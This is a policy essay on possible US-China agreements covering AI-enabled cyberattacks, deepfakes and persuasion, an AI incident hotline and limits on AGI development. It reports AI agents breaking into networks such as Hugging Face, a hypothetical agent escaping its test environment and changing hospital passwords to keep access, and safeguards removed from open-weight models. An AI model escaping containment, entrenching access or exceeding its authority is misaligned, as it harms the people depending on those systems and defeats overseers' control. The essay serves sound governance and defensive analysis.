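If a treaty bans only cyberattacks that cause damage, each side can keep access to the other's power grid and still claim to be complying. In 2024 the United States and its allies said that a Chinese group, Volt Typhoon, had kept access to American energy, water and transport systems, in some cases for at least five years, so that it could disrupt them in a crisis. China denied it. A ban on access would also prohibit most online espionage, and no major power would comply with that.

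AI agents make the problem worse because they shorten the time between spying and attack. A human team that breaks into a network may need weeks to prepare sabotage, and the defenders may notice it in that time. An agent that can take over a research network in 15 hours might need only a new instruction to start deleting the files it was copying. No complete solution exists, but governments could agree to forbid intrusions into a few kinds of system where they would be especially dangerous, and accept spying elsewhere.

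### Off-limits targets

Xiao suggests that the two governments identify protected categories of infrastructure and draw up voluntary "negative lists" of unacceptable AI-enabled cyber activities. Hospitals are the easiest case because their locations are public and shutting them down brings little military benefit. The Red Cross is developing a digital emblem that would mark hospitals' computers as protected, much as a red cross marks an ambulance. Developers could program agents to leave any system that displayed it. This could prevent accidental attacks, though it would not stop criminals and might even help them find victims.

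Payment systems are harder to put off limits, because governments have long used banking data to trace terrorists and spies and won't agree to stay out altogether. They could still promise not to alter records or interrupt payments. China and the United States both depend on international banking, so either would probably suffer from an attack that spread. Russia has less to lose, because sanctions have already cut many of its banks off from Western payments.

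The case for a ban on access is strongest for nuclear command, because even a spying tool there could look like preparation for a first strike. But a total ban would be hard to trust, because intelligence about a rival's nuclear forces is so valuable and a government won't list the computers that carry its launch orders. Governments would give up less by promising only to keep autonomous agents out of nuclear command and early warning, since human spies could continue their work. A person would then at least have considered the risk before each step. However, the victim might not be able to tell whether an intruder was a person or an agent, so it would have to rely mainly on the other side to keep its promise.

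### A duty to stop agents

The 2015 UN norm against letting a state's territory be used for cyberattacks applies only to attacks the government knows about. An agreement could also require a government to act once another state sends it technical evidence of an attack, such as the addresses of the attacking servers. That government would have to find the operator and stop the AI agent by a deadline, even if it disputed who was to blame.

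The deadline would have to be short. Britain plans to make essential services report serious cyberattacks within 24 hours, but GPT-6.2 Astra's median run on Zero Energy lasted 15.4 hours, so an agent that fast could often finish before the deadline. A limit of two or three hours would be more useful, but officials could meet it only if cloud companies and developers kept staff on call with authority to shut an agent down.

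States could abuse such a duty by demanding that a rival switch off lawful services. To limit this, the agreement could allow only a brief suspension unless the complaining state supplied more evidence. Doing so would reveal what that state's defenders can detect, so it might sometimes prefer to stay silent. An agent could also copy itself to servers in a third country, so a duty that bound only China and the United States would leave gaps.

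### Controls on release

Governments could require developers to test each model's cyber skills and restrict the most capable models to trusted users. OpenAI already does some of this voluntarily, and its public version of GPT-6 Astra refuses advanced cyber requests. Such controls are worthwhile because attacks are cheap. At $168 a run, somebody with unrestricted access to GPT-6.2 Astra could attack 1,000 networks for about $168,000, although many real networks would have defenders, which Zero Energy lacked.

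These controls don't work once a developer publishes a model's weights, the numbers that training produces. Anyone with enough chips can then run the model and remove its safeguards, and no one can recall it. AISI found that recent open-weight models performed about as well on cyber tasks as closed models from four to seven months earlier. The NCSC expects open models comparable to Astra during 2027. American restrictions alone would therefore give defenders little more than several months to repair their systems.

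To gain more time, the United States would need China's agreement, because Chinese companies publish many of the best open models. That agreement would be hard to get, because those companies compete partly by giving their weights away and Beijing could see the proposal as an attempt to preserve the American lead. Open models also help defenders. Xiao writes that an open model from the Chinese company Z.ai helped contain the attack on Hugging Face.

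A more acceptable rule might delay the release of models above an agreed level of cyber capability while defenders in both countries use them to find and fix flaws. Outsiders could check part of this without inspections by testing released models. In July, AISI and its American counterpart tested Moonshot's open model Kimi K3 and found that it trailed the leading closed US models on cyber capability. Such a test can show that a model should not have been released, but only after its release.

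### Stolen weights

Theft of a closed model's weights would undo release controls even if every developer followed them. The thief would get the result of an enormous training run and could remove the safeguards. Attacks by the stolen copy would also be harder to attribute, because they could look like the work of the original developer's agents.

Chinese intelligence would break the 2015 pledge between the United States and China if it stole the weights of an American model for a Chinese company to sell. Stealing them to help the army plan operations would count as ordinary espionage, which the pledge does not forbid. A new agreement could ban the theft of weights for any purpose, but the United States would gain more than China, which has fewer leading models to protect. China would expect something in return, perhaps relief from export controls on chips.

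It would also be hard to prove that a model had been stolen. A rival's model that closely resembled an American one might have been stolen, developed independently or distilled, meaning trained on the American model's answers. American officials and companies were already arguing about distillation after the release of Kimi K3, and Bessent raised the possibility of sanctions. A ban that didn't distinguish distillation from breaking into a developer's network would lead to constant accusations.

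Washington and Beijing have a clearer common interest in keeping model weights away from criminals and other states. Each could require its developers to meet a minimum security standard, and promise to warn the other if a model with Critical-level cyber skills leaked. Neither would have to trust the other to give up spying. Governments might delay a warning because it would be embarrassing and would tell the rival that it could steal a copy from the thief. But a stolen model could attack networks in both countries within a day, and defenders would need to know what they were facing.

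## How could agreements limit AI-driven information warfare?

Governments probably won't agree to stop trying to influence each other's publics, because they disagree about which messages count as an attack. They are more likely to agree not to fake statements by each other's leaders or the signals that warn of a nuclear attack. Such forgeries are also more likely to start a war than other attempts at influence.

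### Slow influence and sudden forgeries

A state may need years to turn a rival's public against an alliance. It has to reach millions of people, and the rival's government has time to notice and respond. But a forgery in a crisis may only have to fool a few people for a few minutes. If a president sees a fake video of an enemy general ordering a missile launch, he may have to react before anyone can examine it.

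Hoaxers could impersonate officials before AI could imitate voices. During the terrorist attack on Mumbai in November 2008, a caller who claimed to be India's foreign minister threatened Pakistan's president with war. Pakistan put its air force on high alert, and India had to explain that its minister had made no such call. Software can now imitate a voice convincingly. According to the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, someone has already imitated the voice of Marco Rubio, the US Secretary of State, to try to get information from his counterparts.

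Leaders also have radars, spies and advisers, so a single forged video would rarely persuade them to attack. The security scholar Herbert Lin is more concerned about volume. Drollette (2026), in *Introduction*, quotes his warning that AI could raise the risk of nuclear escalation by "overloading analysts" and "compressing decision timelines". A forgery that staff could expose in an hour is dangerous if it arrives among hundreds of others and leaders must decide in ten minutes.

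### Forgeries in the India-Pakistan fighting

Nuclear-armed India and Pakistan fought for four days in May 2025. Much of the false material was old or unrelated footage, including a video game clip posted by a Pakistani government account. But someone altered a 2024 video of Pakistan's military spokesman, Ahmed Sharif Chaudhry, so that he seemed to admit the loss of two fighter jets. ISD's *Missiles and misinformation* (2025) reports that the two most viewed posts of the video on X had about 825,000 and 365,000 views, and that neither carried a correction. The forgery reached prime-time television debates, according to The News Minute's *Deepfakes, voice clones and AI images amplified disinformation on India-Pak conflict*. Alt News found that Indian news outlets had published reports based on it and later deleted them.

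A false claim that India had destroyed the port of Karachi spread even further. At least ten Indian news channels repeated it. The next day, a post on the port's official account announced "heavy damage" from an Indian strike. The port blamed the post on a hacker.

There is no public evidence that commanders on either side acted on these forgeries. South Asian Voices argues that disinformation left less room for de-escalation. This is plausible, because a government may look weak if it stops fighting while its public believes it is winning easily. But both governments accepted a ceasefire within days. The episode is good evidence that a forgery can get into national news during a nuclear crisis, but much weaker evidence that it can change what leaders do.

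In Russia, forgers may have misled their own side, which is more worrying for decision-making. In October 2026 Russian commanders told President Vladimir Putin that they had captured the Ukrainian town of Dobropillia, and the defence ministry released drone footage of soldiers waving flags there. *Putin Humiliated as His Troops Are Caught Faking Victories*, a Daily Beast article relaying a Financial Times investigation, reports that at least one clip appears to have been altered with AI and that Ukrainian forces still held positions in the town in November. A person familiar with Putin's thinking said that officers pass exaggerated claims upwards and then receive orders that assume the claims are true. It is uncertain whether Putin himself was misled, and no agreement with a rival could prevent officers from deceiving their own leaders.

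### What the persuasion experiments measured

The best evidence on slow influence comes from four experiments in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues), which first appeared in June 2026 and analysed 18,978 text conversations with 6,923 people. In three of the experiments, participants rated a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it with a human or an AI for a median of 14 minutes without being told which, and rated it again. A control group chatted with an AI about a non-political topic.

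| Persuader | Shift towards the persuader's side, in points, compared with the control group |
| --- | --- |
| 132 ordinary participants | 4.7 |
| 19 professional canvassers | 6.9 |
| 87 top performers from a persuasion tournament | 7.2 |
| 56 elite debaters, including four world champions | 8.3 |
| 43 of the same debaters after coaching | 9.7 |
| AI limited to a debater's speed and message length | About 10 |
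| AI without those limits | About 13 to 14 |

The debaters had chosen the topics, prepared for about eight hours and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. AI's advantage seems to come from quantity. The AI replied almost at once with 294 words on average, while a debater took about 95 seconds to write 54. Inaccurate claims persuaded about as well as accurate ones, and participants mostly could not tell them apart. A treaty against false statements would therefore leave a state free to use most of this advantage, because a large number of selected true claims might work just as well.

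The effects also faded. Five to ten months later, AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' from 7.3 to an undetectable 0.4. In the fourth experiment, participants could give part of a £1 bonus to charity. AI raised donations by about 21 pence per person and canvassers raised them by about 7 pence, but neither effect was detectable about four and a half months later.

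These participants were paid to talk to a stranger, whereas a foreign government would have to get people to give it 14 minutes voluntarily, perhaps repeatedly. Hackenburg and colleagues note that reach may matter more than skill. They did not measure votes in a real election or any government's decisions, so the results don't show that AI persuasion has changed events.

### How states use AI for influence

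Most of the recent documented operations use forged video, unlike the experiments, which used long conversations. *Russia Is Integrating AI Models into Its Cognitive Warfare Campaign Against Ukraine* (Bern, 2026) describes Russian sources using AI videos to falsely claim that Russia has seized Ukrainian territory. Bern's organization, the Institute for the Study of War, has identified 35 such videos. Separate military units and bloggers seem to have made them without central coordination, although state media and the defence ministry have shared some (Știrile ProTV, *Victorii false ale Rusiei*). Pro-Kremlin channels also spread forged videos of two Ukrainian lawmakers calling for surrender, which got about 130,000 views in two weeks (gen-ai.news, *Pro-Kremlin deepfakes put surrender rhetoric in the mouths of Ukrainian lawmakers*, 2026). BOOM, an Indian fact-checking organization, traced a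 campaign of AI videos against India to accounts in Pakistan, but an account's location does not prove that a government runs it.

Views and video counts don't show whether anyone changed their mind, but the suspicion of an influence operation can have large effects. In December 2024, Romania's constitutional court annulled the first round of a presidential election after intelligence documents described a coordinated campaign on TikTok, although nobody has established how many votes the campaign changed.

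### Why no treaty forbids information warfare

Governments that joined a 1936 League of Nations convention promised to stop radio broadcasts that incited war or spread false news likely to harm international understanding. Germany, Italy, Japan and the United States did not join, and Britain and France withdrew in the 1980s. No treaty that binds the United States, China and Russia now forbids information warfare.

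Russia and China have proposed rules that would restrict much information warfare, under the name "information security". In a 2009 agreement, they and four Central Asian states listed information that harms other states' political systems or their "spiritual, moral and cultural" life as one of the threats to be countered. In 2011 China, Russia, Tajikistan and Uzbekistan proposed a code of conduct to the UN under which states would curb information that undermined other countries' stability. A 2015 revision included a pledge not to use networks to interfere in other states' internal affairs or undermine their political, economic and social stability. Moscow and Beijing see this as ordinary respect for sovereignty, arguing that if a state may not send saboteurs to bring down a government, it should not be allowed to use messages to do so.

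The United States told the UN in 2004 that information security must not restrict people's freedom to seek and share information through any medium and across borders. Britain later told the UN that it rejected the term "information security" because governments could use it to justify controls on expression beyond those that human rights treaties allow. Suppose a British broadcaster accurately reports Russian casualties in Ukraine. The report might well undermine stability in Russia, so under the Russian and Chinese rules Russia could ask Britain to curb it.

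The Western objection is right about the wording, but Western governments sometimes act against foreign content too. The European Union banned the Russian state outlets RT and Sputnik in 2022. Reuters revealed in 2024 that the US military had secretly run a campaign in the Philippines to discredit China's Covid vaccine. Both sides evidently think some foreign messages are harmful enough to stop, but neither would let the other decide which ones.

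The rule of non-intervention in customary international law already covers a small part of the problem. In its 1986 judgment in *Nicaragua v. United States*, the International Court of Justice held that an intervention is unlawful if it coerces a state on matters the state may decide freely, such as its political system or foreign policy. A US State Department lawyer said in 2016 that manipulating another country's election results would be a clear violation. Persuading that country's voters, even with lies, usually isn't a violation, because they can still choose. A false announcement that voting has been postponed is a harder case, since it can keep people from voting. It is unclear whether tricking a president into ordering an attack would count as coercion, so the rule may not cover the most dangerous kind of forgery.

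A ban on forgery would avoid some of this dispute, because inspectors or journalists would only have to check whether a general really made a statement, not whether it was harmful. Governments could still publish whatever they liked in their own names.

### No impersonation of leaders or commanders

Each government would order its armed forces, intelligence services and contractors not to imitate another state's leaders or senior commanders. The laws of war forbid only some deceptions, such as pretending to surrender in order to attack, and generally allow false radio messages to enemy troops. Armies would want to keep that option in wartime, so governments would accept a pledge more easily if it protected all leaders and senior commanders in peacetime and crises, but only heads of state and the commanders of nuclear forces during a war.

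The main weakness is that a state can deny involvement. Neither the forged video of Chaudhry nor the Karachi claim came with proof of who made it, and a state could pay bloggers to do what its services had promised not to. Tracing the author may take longer than the crisis lasts. The agreement could also require a government to say quickly whether its leader made a disputed statement, and to stop its officials and state media from spreading a known forgery. But people may not believe the denial. The Week's *Did India lose 6 jets and a Heron UAV during Operation Sindoor?* (2025) reports that India's government dismissed as AI-made a video that showed its air force chief admitting losses. Earlier that year, the government had taken almost a month to confirm that it had lost any jets.

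### No false signals to early-warning systems

In November 1979, data from a training exercise got into the live computers of the American air defence command and appeared as a massive Soviet missile attack. Fighters took off before officers checked satellites and radars and found that no missiles were coming. A state could deliberately cause a similar false alarm by sending false data to a rival's sensors or inserting it into the network that carries their readings.

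Armed forces would have to keep their cyber and electronic warfare units away from nuclear warning systems. The pledge would extend the one on AI models for nuclear warning to the data those models receive. Neither pledge would restrain a leader who wanted to hide a planned first strike. Terrorists or a third country might also want to start a war between two others. Dumbacher argued in Foreign Affairs that humans should keep control of nuclear early warning until engineers can prevent errors and spoofing. That would help against deception by any of them, provided the officers have sensors that don't share the same data.

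### Authenticated government messages

Governments could attach digital signatures to their official statements and videos. The sender computes the signature from the file with a secret key, and anyone with the matching public key can check that the holder of the secret key signed the file and that nobody has changed it since. Rivals would exchange public keys before a crisis, and newsrooms would check a signature before broadcasting a dramatic statement. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* reports that the United States and China agreed to sign a memorandum on military crisis communications, and they could include digital signatures in it. Any hotline would need similar protection.

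A signature would have helped against the video of Chaudhry, because real statements by a military spokesman would normally carry one. It would also help with a hacked account like Karachi port's, if officials kept the signing key on a separate device. It would not help with a supposed secret recording, because nobody would expect one to be signed. Leaders would also have to give up some spontaneity, since an unsigned late-night post by a president would look suspicious even if he wrote it.

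A signature also can't make a statement true. In October 2022 Russia's defence minister himself telephoned his Western counterparts and falsely claimed that Ukraine was preparing a "dirty bomb". In Drollette's summary, the Ukrainian scholar Polina Sinovets argues that Putin wanted to justify in advance his own possible use of a nuclear weapon and to protect a difficult Russian retreat.

### Marks of origin on synthetic media

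AI developers can put a hidden watermark in the images, sound and video their models produce, or attach a record of how a file was made. Platforms would have to detect these marks and display them. The Millennium Project recommends that an AGI always identify its output as AI, and that governments demonstrate how they prevent deepfakes and disinformation. China and the European Union already require some marking by law, so this may be the easiest of the four limits to agree on. However, the text should avoid the word "disinformation", which would reopen the dispute over information security.

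Marking messages as AI-generated would do little against AI persuasion. Hackenburg and colleagues cite earlier research in which such labels did not make messages less persuasive. Marking could do more against forged videos, because their effect depends on people believing that the event happened.

Forgers can still avoid the marks by using a model whose developer doesn't add them, or remove an attached record by filming a screen. Some of the Russian videos apparently came from OpenAI's Sora, and the *Financial Times*, as cited by Fakti.bg, expects Russian sources to move to ByteDance's Seedance or to Russian models as OpenAI withdraws Sora. Platforms also apply labels unevenly. In May 2025, X tagged every identical copy of a forged clip of President Trump that ISD found, but the two leading posts of the Chaudhry video had no correction from users.

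Camera makers could have cameras digitally sign genuine footage as they record it. Much real evidence from a war would still be unsigned, because it comes from soldiers' and civilians' phones. During a crisis, newsrooms could agree to hold unsigned video of a leader or commander for an hour or two while they call that person's office. This would sometimes delay a true story, but it might have kept the faked admission by Pakistan's spokesman off Indian television.

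## How could rivals warn each other before an incident becomes a crisis?

Governments can agree in advance which officials will notify each other within hours if an AI system causes harm across a border. The United States and China decided in September 2026 to set up such a channel, but by early December there was no public report that it was working. Existing hotlines between the two countries have failed several times when Washington most needed them, because Beijing did not answer.

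### The talks from Geneva to Shenzhen

Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed to talks on AI when they met near San Francisco in November 2023, and officials held the first round in Geneva on 14 May 2024. Four people who attended told the Los Angeles Times that the Chinese delegation treated American worries about runaway AI as almost theoretical and soon turned to export controls (*Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk*, 2026). According to Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*, the National Security Council and the State Department led for the United States, while China's delegation came mainly from the foreign ministry's department for North America and Oceania, not from the agencies that usually negotiate on AI. China seemed to see the talks largely as a way to steady the relationship.

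The Geneva talks produced no joint statement. Six months later, Biden and Xi met in Lima and made their statement on nuclear weapons, but the Geneva channel did not continue after the change of administration in Washington, as Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* recounts.

President Donald Trump's officials showed little interest in reviving it until the spring of 2026, when the hacking ability of Anthropic's Mythos model alarmed both governments. Trump visited Beijing in mid-May, and on 19 May China's foreign ministry announced that the leaders had agreed to a dialogue between their governments, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wanted a protocol to keep powerful models away from non-state actors, and expected talks within four to eight weeks. Trump was less sure, telling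 Fox News that guardrails were hard to set up "when we are competing with each other".

The talks took four months to arrange. Bessent met Vice Premier He Lifeng in New York on 20 September, and their teams discussed AI during wider trade consultations (China Daily, *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues*, 2026). Xi then made a state visit to Washington, and each government published its own list of results. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (ChinaTechNews, 2026) quotes the AI passages from the White House and China's State Council. The Chinese wording also appears in *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (Xinhua, 2026).

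| | White House, 25 September | State Council, 26 September |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Name of the talks | "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" | "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" |
| Status | The two countries "established" it | They "agree on the establishment" of it |
| Purpose | To exchange views on risks and benefits | The same |
| Next exchange | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
| Channel | For "SI incidents" | For "AI incidents" |

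The texts are nearly identical apart from the name. Berkowitz (2026) reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that the White House claimed both sides had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence". Mint's *US-China AI hotline?* quotes China's foreign ministry as replying only that it "respects the US side's wording". The term is harmless while everyone understands it to mean AI, but it usually means something far beyond current systems. A government that wanted to avoid reporting an embarrassing accident could later argue that an ordinary AI agent was not "super intelligence". Neither text defines an incident, names an office or sets a deadline for a warning.

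On 10 November Bessent told the National Committee on US-China Relations that the two countries were establishing a direct channel so that either could promptly warn the other of serious incidents. He also expected them to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), from the Russian state agency Sputnik. His phrasing suggests that the channel was still unfinished six weeks after the summit.

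Six days later the US Commerce Department restricted Chinese companies' remote access to advanced chips. Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November and reached their unwritten understanding on military AI. Xi also called for more communication and coordination on AI safety risks, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* describes promises of more cooperation on AI but no major breakthrough. Neither side seems to have announced that the November exchange took place.

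### How a warning would travel

The U.S. and Chinese governments have published no procedure, so the best guide to how a channel might work is a provisional design from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank. *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents*, by Karson Elmgren and Clarissa Koh, proposes a voluntary arrangement with three tiers, which determine when and how officials use the channel.

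They define an incident as a single event in which an AI system's malfunction, compromise, misuse or unexpected behaviour endangers life or property and calls for an urgent, large-scale response. A model that slowly gets worse doesn't count. They would also leave out clearly hostile acts by a state, which governments should handle elsewhere.

This is a fairly high threshold. The attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents in July probably would not have met it, because the attack put nobody in danger. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, suggested a much lower threshold in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*: an agent's unauthorized access to websites or other internet resources in either country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expected the two sides to concentrate on serious physical or economic harm. A low threshold would give officials regular practice,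 but they would spend a lot of time on break-ins that did no damage. It would make sense to report those in a monthly summary and save urgent calls for the serious harm Chan described.

Leaving out hostile acts is harder to apply, because officials would usually have to call before they knew whether an act was hostile.

Triolo thinks each country would first need rules requiring its major AI companies to report serious incidents to the government. Elmgren and Koh admit reporting is underdeveloped in both countries, but would start setting up the channel anyway because that will take time. Starting early seems right, but many early warnings would then come from the victim's country, much as Hugging Face disclosed July's attack before OpenAI recognized the agents as its own.

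In one version of the IAPS design, the State Department would make and receive the calls for the United States, with technical help from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the government's main contact with AI developers. China's foreign ministry would do the same with help from the Cyberspace Administration of China, which oversees security assessments of models before release. Elmgren and Koh prefer civilian agencies because military contacts are more likely to stop when relations worsen. So far, the Treasury has led for the United States. Huxiu's *中美AI具体谈了什么？* (2026), a Chinese commentary, notes that no Chinese agency has clearly taken responsibility for the hotline.

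The existing defence phone line would be too slow. Officials have to request a call 48 hours ahead, and in that time GPT-6.2 Astra, working at its median speed, could take over AISI's hardest test network three times.

Elmgren and Koh would limit messages to technical facts and exclude accusations, intelligence and policy disputes. A warning might contain the time, the affected systems, the addresses of the servers involved and a way to stop the agent. The sender would withhold the model's weights and anything about how the developer built it. The sender would find it harder to decide whether to reveal the software flaw the agent exploited, because the victim needs to know about the flaw to repair its systems, but the victim's intelligence services could use it against the sender. Triolo expects that how long the channel lasts will depend on how well the two sides protect such information.

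### An agent in a hospital network

Suppose an American company is testing an AI agent, and the agent escapes its test environment and gets into a network shared by nine hospitals in Chengdu. The agent changes the administrators' passwords to keep its access, and doctors can no longer open patient records.

| Hours after the lockout | What happens |
| --- | --- |
| 0 | The hospitals start turning ambulances away. |
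| 2 | Chinese investigators trace the intruder to rented servers in Oregon. |
| 3 | The foreign ministry calls the State Department and sends the addresses and times. It accuses nobody. |
| 4 | CAISI asks the cloud company who rents the servers, then telephones the developer. |
| 6 | The developer finds the agent in its logs and shuts it down. |
| 7 | The State Department explains what happened, and sends the new passwords and a list of every system the agent touched. |
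| 30 | Technical staff from both countries compare their records. |

Without a warning channel, Chinese leaders would know at hour 2 only that someone using American servers had attacked hospitals. If this happened during a dispute over Taiwan, some of them might want to retaliate the same day.

The passwords are probably the most persuasive part of the American reply. Anyone can invent a story about an escaped agent, but if the government had ordered the attack, sharing the passwords would mean undoing its own work within hours. That makes them better evidence of innocence than an apology, though not proof, because an attacker might have wanted only to test its access.

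The example goes well because the developer recognizes its agent two hours after CAISI starts asking. OpenAI needed about a week to do the same in July. If the developer found nothing, the State Department could only reply that it didn't know yet, and Chinese officials might reasonably suspect it of stalling. The two governments could agree beforehand to send updates every few hours listing the companies they have asked. They could also suspend the suspect servers while they look.

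### What earlier hotlines achieved

The United States and the Soviet Union set up their hotline in 1963, after a missile crisis in which messages between the leaders had taken hours to arrive. It carried written text, which gave translators time and left less room for mistakes. During the Arab-Israeli war of June 1967, President Lyndon Johnson used it to tell Moscow that American aircraft were flying to help the Liberty, a damaged American ship, rather than to join the fighting. An AI channel would likewise carry explanations of things the other side can see but may misread.

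The United States and the Soviet Union set up Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers in 1987. Their staff exchange routine notices, such as those for missile tests, so they use the equipment constantly and know what a normal message looks like. In 2013 Washington and Moscow extended the centres' work to cyber incidents, as War on the Rocks recounts. Elmgren and Koh want the AI channel to carry regular non-emergency messages for the same reason. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) argue in *Before the first AI crisis* that Washington and Beijing need a habit of talking.

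China's record with hotlines is less encouraging. In 1999 American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, which Washington called a mistake, and in 2001 an American surveillance plane collided with a Chinese fighter near Hainan Island. Both times, according to Elmgren and Koh, American calls on the hotline went unanswered. The defence line also went unused when Nancy Pelosi, the Speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited Taiwan in 2022, and again after a Chinese balloon crossed the United States in 2023. Some Chinese officials have compared crisis channels to seat belts for a reckless driver. They want American ships and aircraft to stay further from China, and think a hotline makes it safer for them to come close. This objection applies less to escaped AI agents, which no government wants, although Beijing might still refuse a call because it is displeased about something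 else.

Under the Military Maritime Consultative Agreement (MMCA) of 1998, American and Chinese officers meet, normally every year, to discuss encounters between their ships and aircraft. The agreement did not prevent the 2001 collision between an American surveillance plane and a Chinese fighter, but the two sides used it to discuss the collision later that year. China cancelled the meetings after Nancy Pelosi visited Taiwan in August 2022, and they did not resume until April 2024.

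Another IAPS proposal, Godek and Elmgren's *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, takes the MMCA as a model. A coordinating group would oversee smaller groups of technical officials, company representatives and cybersecurity staff, some of them military. They would agree on definitions, share information routinely, set procedures for warnings and review incidents afterwards. Godek and Elmgren conclude from earlier talks that such meetings can last if they are regular and narrow, and if both sides benefit. The MMCA's record supports this conclusion for the reviews, which can wait until tempers cool, but gives little reason to expect that a rival would answer on the day of a crisis.

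Putting the channel in civilian agencies would help less than Elmgren and Koh hope. Five of the eight measures that China announced after Pelosi's visit to Taiwan suspended civilian cooperation, including on climate change and illegal drugs. The other three concerned military talks.

A better safeguard would be to send warnings as written messages to a duty officer, as the nuclear centres do. Taking a call from an American president is a political act in Beijing, but a duty officer can confirm receipt of a message without making a political gesture. Even if the officer has orders not to reply, someone can still read the warning, whereas an unanswered phone call delivers no warning at all.

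### A case the channel might have missed

A warning channel between rivals leaves many dangers uncovered, as a false intelligence report that nearly caused a clash in the spring of 2026 shows. According to CNN's account, as retold by Huxiu, an American military analyst used a chatbot to process information on a Chinese cargo ship in the Middle East, and it wrongly reported that the ship was carrying parts for nuclear weapons to Iran. Aircraft had taken off and special forces had assembled to board the ship when a senior analyst reread the report and found it baseless. The Pentagon declined to discuss the account.

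The officers could not have sent a warning beforehand, because they did not know there was an error. They could have asked Beijing about the cargo, but that would have given the operation away, so keeping the peace depended on a second person checking the machine's work. A channel would have helped only after the boarding, when Washington needed to explain itself. The civilian channel that Elmgren and Koh propose excludes intelligence, so the explanation would have had to go through military contacts. Those contacts may improve if the two armed forces conclude the memorandum on crisis communication that they promised in September.

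A channel also doesn't restrain AI development or provide verification, and a government planning an attack could use it to lie. War on the Rocks suggests that such measures can still provide early warning, because a rival reveals its intentions when it departs from its usual behaviour. Such departures would be hard to rely on as a warning with China, whose silence in 2022 was a protest and not a sign of an attack.

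### What Chinese analysts say Beijing wants

*China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic* collects views that Chinese scholars published around the Beijing summit in May. These views are not official policy, but several of the scholars favour a US-China communication channel. Xiao, of Tsinghua University, calls a sweeping framework unrealistic and wants narrow steps, such as joint exercises, common terms and a way to communicate about incidents. Sun Chenghao, also at Tsinghua, thinks a complete ban on AI in nuclear command is unrealistic and wants agreed red lines for its use.

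Cai Cuihong of Fudan University says that exchanges about incidents and testing must be reciprocal, and that China would not accept being "folded passively into" rules that the United States defined alone. Cai also doesn't want AI security to become an excuse for restricting open-source models or scientific exchange. Huxiu identifies the same dispute in the negotiations, where the two sides have not settled who decides whether an incident seriously threatens national security. Defining a serious threat by observable damage, such as a hospital having to turn patients away, would give neither government that power.

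Officially, Beijing also wants the United Nations to be the main channel for AI governance. Foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun said so on 28 September when a reporter suggested that the new arrangement mostly reflected American thinking, according to Sputnik's *中国外交部谈中美人工智能对话机制* (2026). This position is compatible with a bilateral hotline, but it suggests that China won't treat one as the start of a two-country regime.

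The American and Chinese governments distrust each other. Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, told the Los Angeles Times that Chinese officials "naturally" see any American proposal to limit a capability as a trap. A communication channel avoids this problem because it doesn't limit any capability, which may be why the two governments could agree on one so quickly once they met.

### A first step or a substitute?

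Supporters of confidence-building measures expect them to make it easier to agree on real limits later. Melanie Sisson of Brookings told VOA that even a modest agreement could be a foundation for later cooperation. If China used an incident channel to report twenty incidents over two years, and private security companies independently confirmed most of them, American officials would have some evidence that Chinese reports were honest. They would also have a tested definition of an incident to put in a treaty.

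The opposing view is that leaders will settle for the channel alone. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that Trump has approved it while rejecting "anything to control or stifle" the technology. War on the Rocks warns that negotiating such measures can become an end in itself.

The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union signed a partial ban on nuclear tests within two months of the hotline agreement, but fear after the missile crisis probably explains both agreements. The first limits on long-range missiles took another nine years. Even with the hotline in place, the Soviet nuclear stockpile grew roughly tenfold between 1963 and the mid-1980s.

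A channel can only replace limits that governments would otherwise have accepted. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thinks the September results may be close to the most that relations between the two countries allow. If so, the channel has not replaced any limits so far. That is more likely to happen after a serious accident, when the public may demand limits and leaders could offer a better hotline instead. The reviews that Godek and Elmgren propose could make that substitution harder if reviewers examined whether a limit on testing or release would have prevented each serious incident, and if the two governments published the findings.

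## What would an agreement to limit AGI development itself contain?

The most detailed proposal would have the United States and China lead a ban on training AI models with more than a fixed amount of computing power. Governments would also move most AI chips into monitored buildings and outlaw research that makes general-purpose AI more capable or cheaper to train. Milder proposals would slow AI development, license it or share it between countries. The US and Chinese governments currently reject even a slowdown.

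### Why rules on use may not be enough

Rules on drones, hacking and forged videos leave the commitment problem largely unsolved, because they restrict what a state does with AI without limiting how powerful its AI becomes. A limit on development could reduce the expected shift in power.

States can also change how they use AI much faster than they can develop it. A navy can load new software onto its boats overnight, but a developer needs months and a building full of chips to train a frontier model. A promise not to order cyberattacks would not have stopped the agents that broke into Hugging Face in July, because nobody ordered them to.

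The argument is weaker if the shift in power would be small. If Fearon is right that nuclear weapons would still protect a state that had fallen behind in AI, limits on use and reliable communication might be enough to keep the peace. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute argue for a halt mainly because they fear that superintelligence would escape human control and cause human extinction. But they point out that governments could also support a halt to prevent conflict or mass unemployment.

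### A council of two

A November 2025 draft agreement by Scher and colleagues would forbid its parties from developing artificial superintelligence, which it defines as AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. The draft doesn't ban AGI by name, but Scher and colleagues want its limits to stop development before anyone builds an AGI that could automate AI research.

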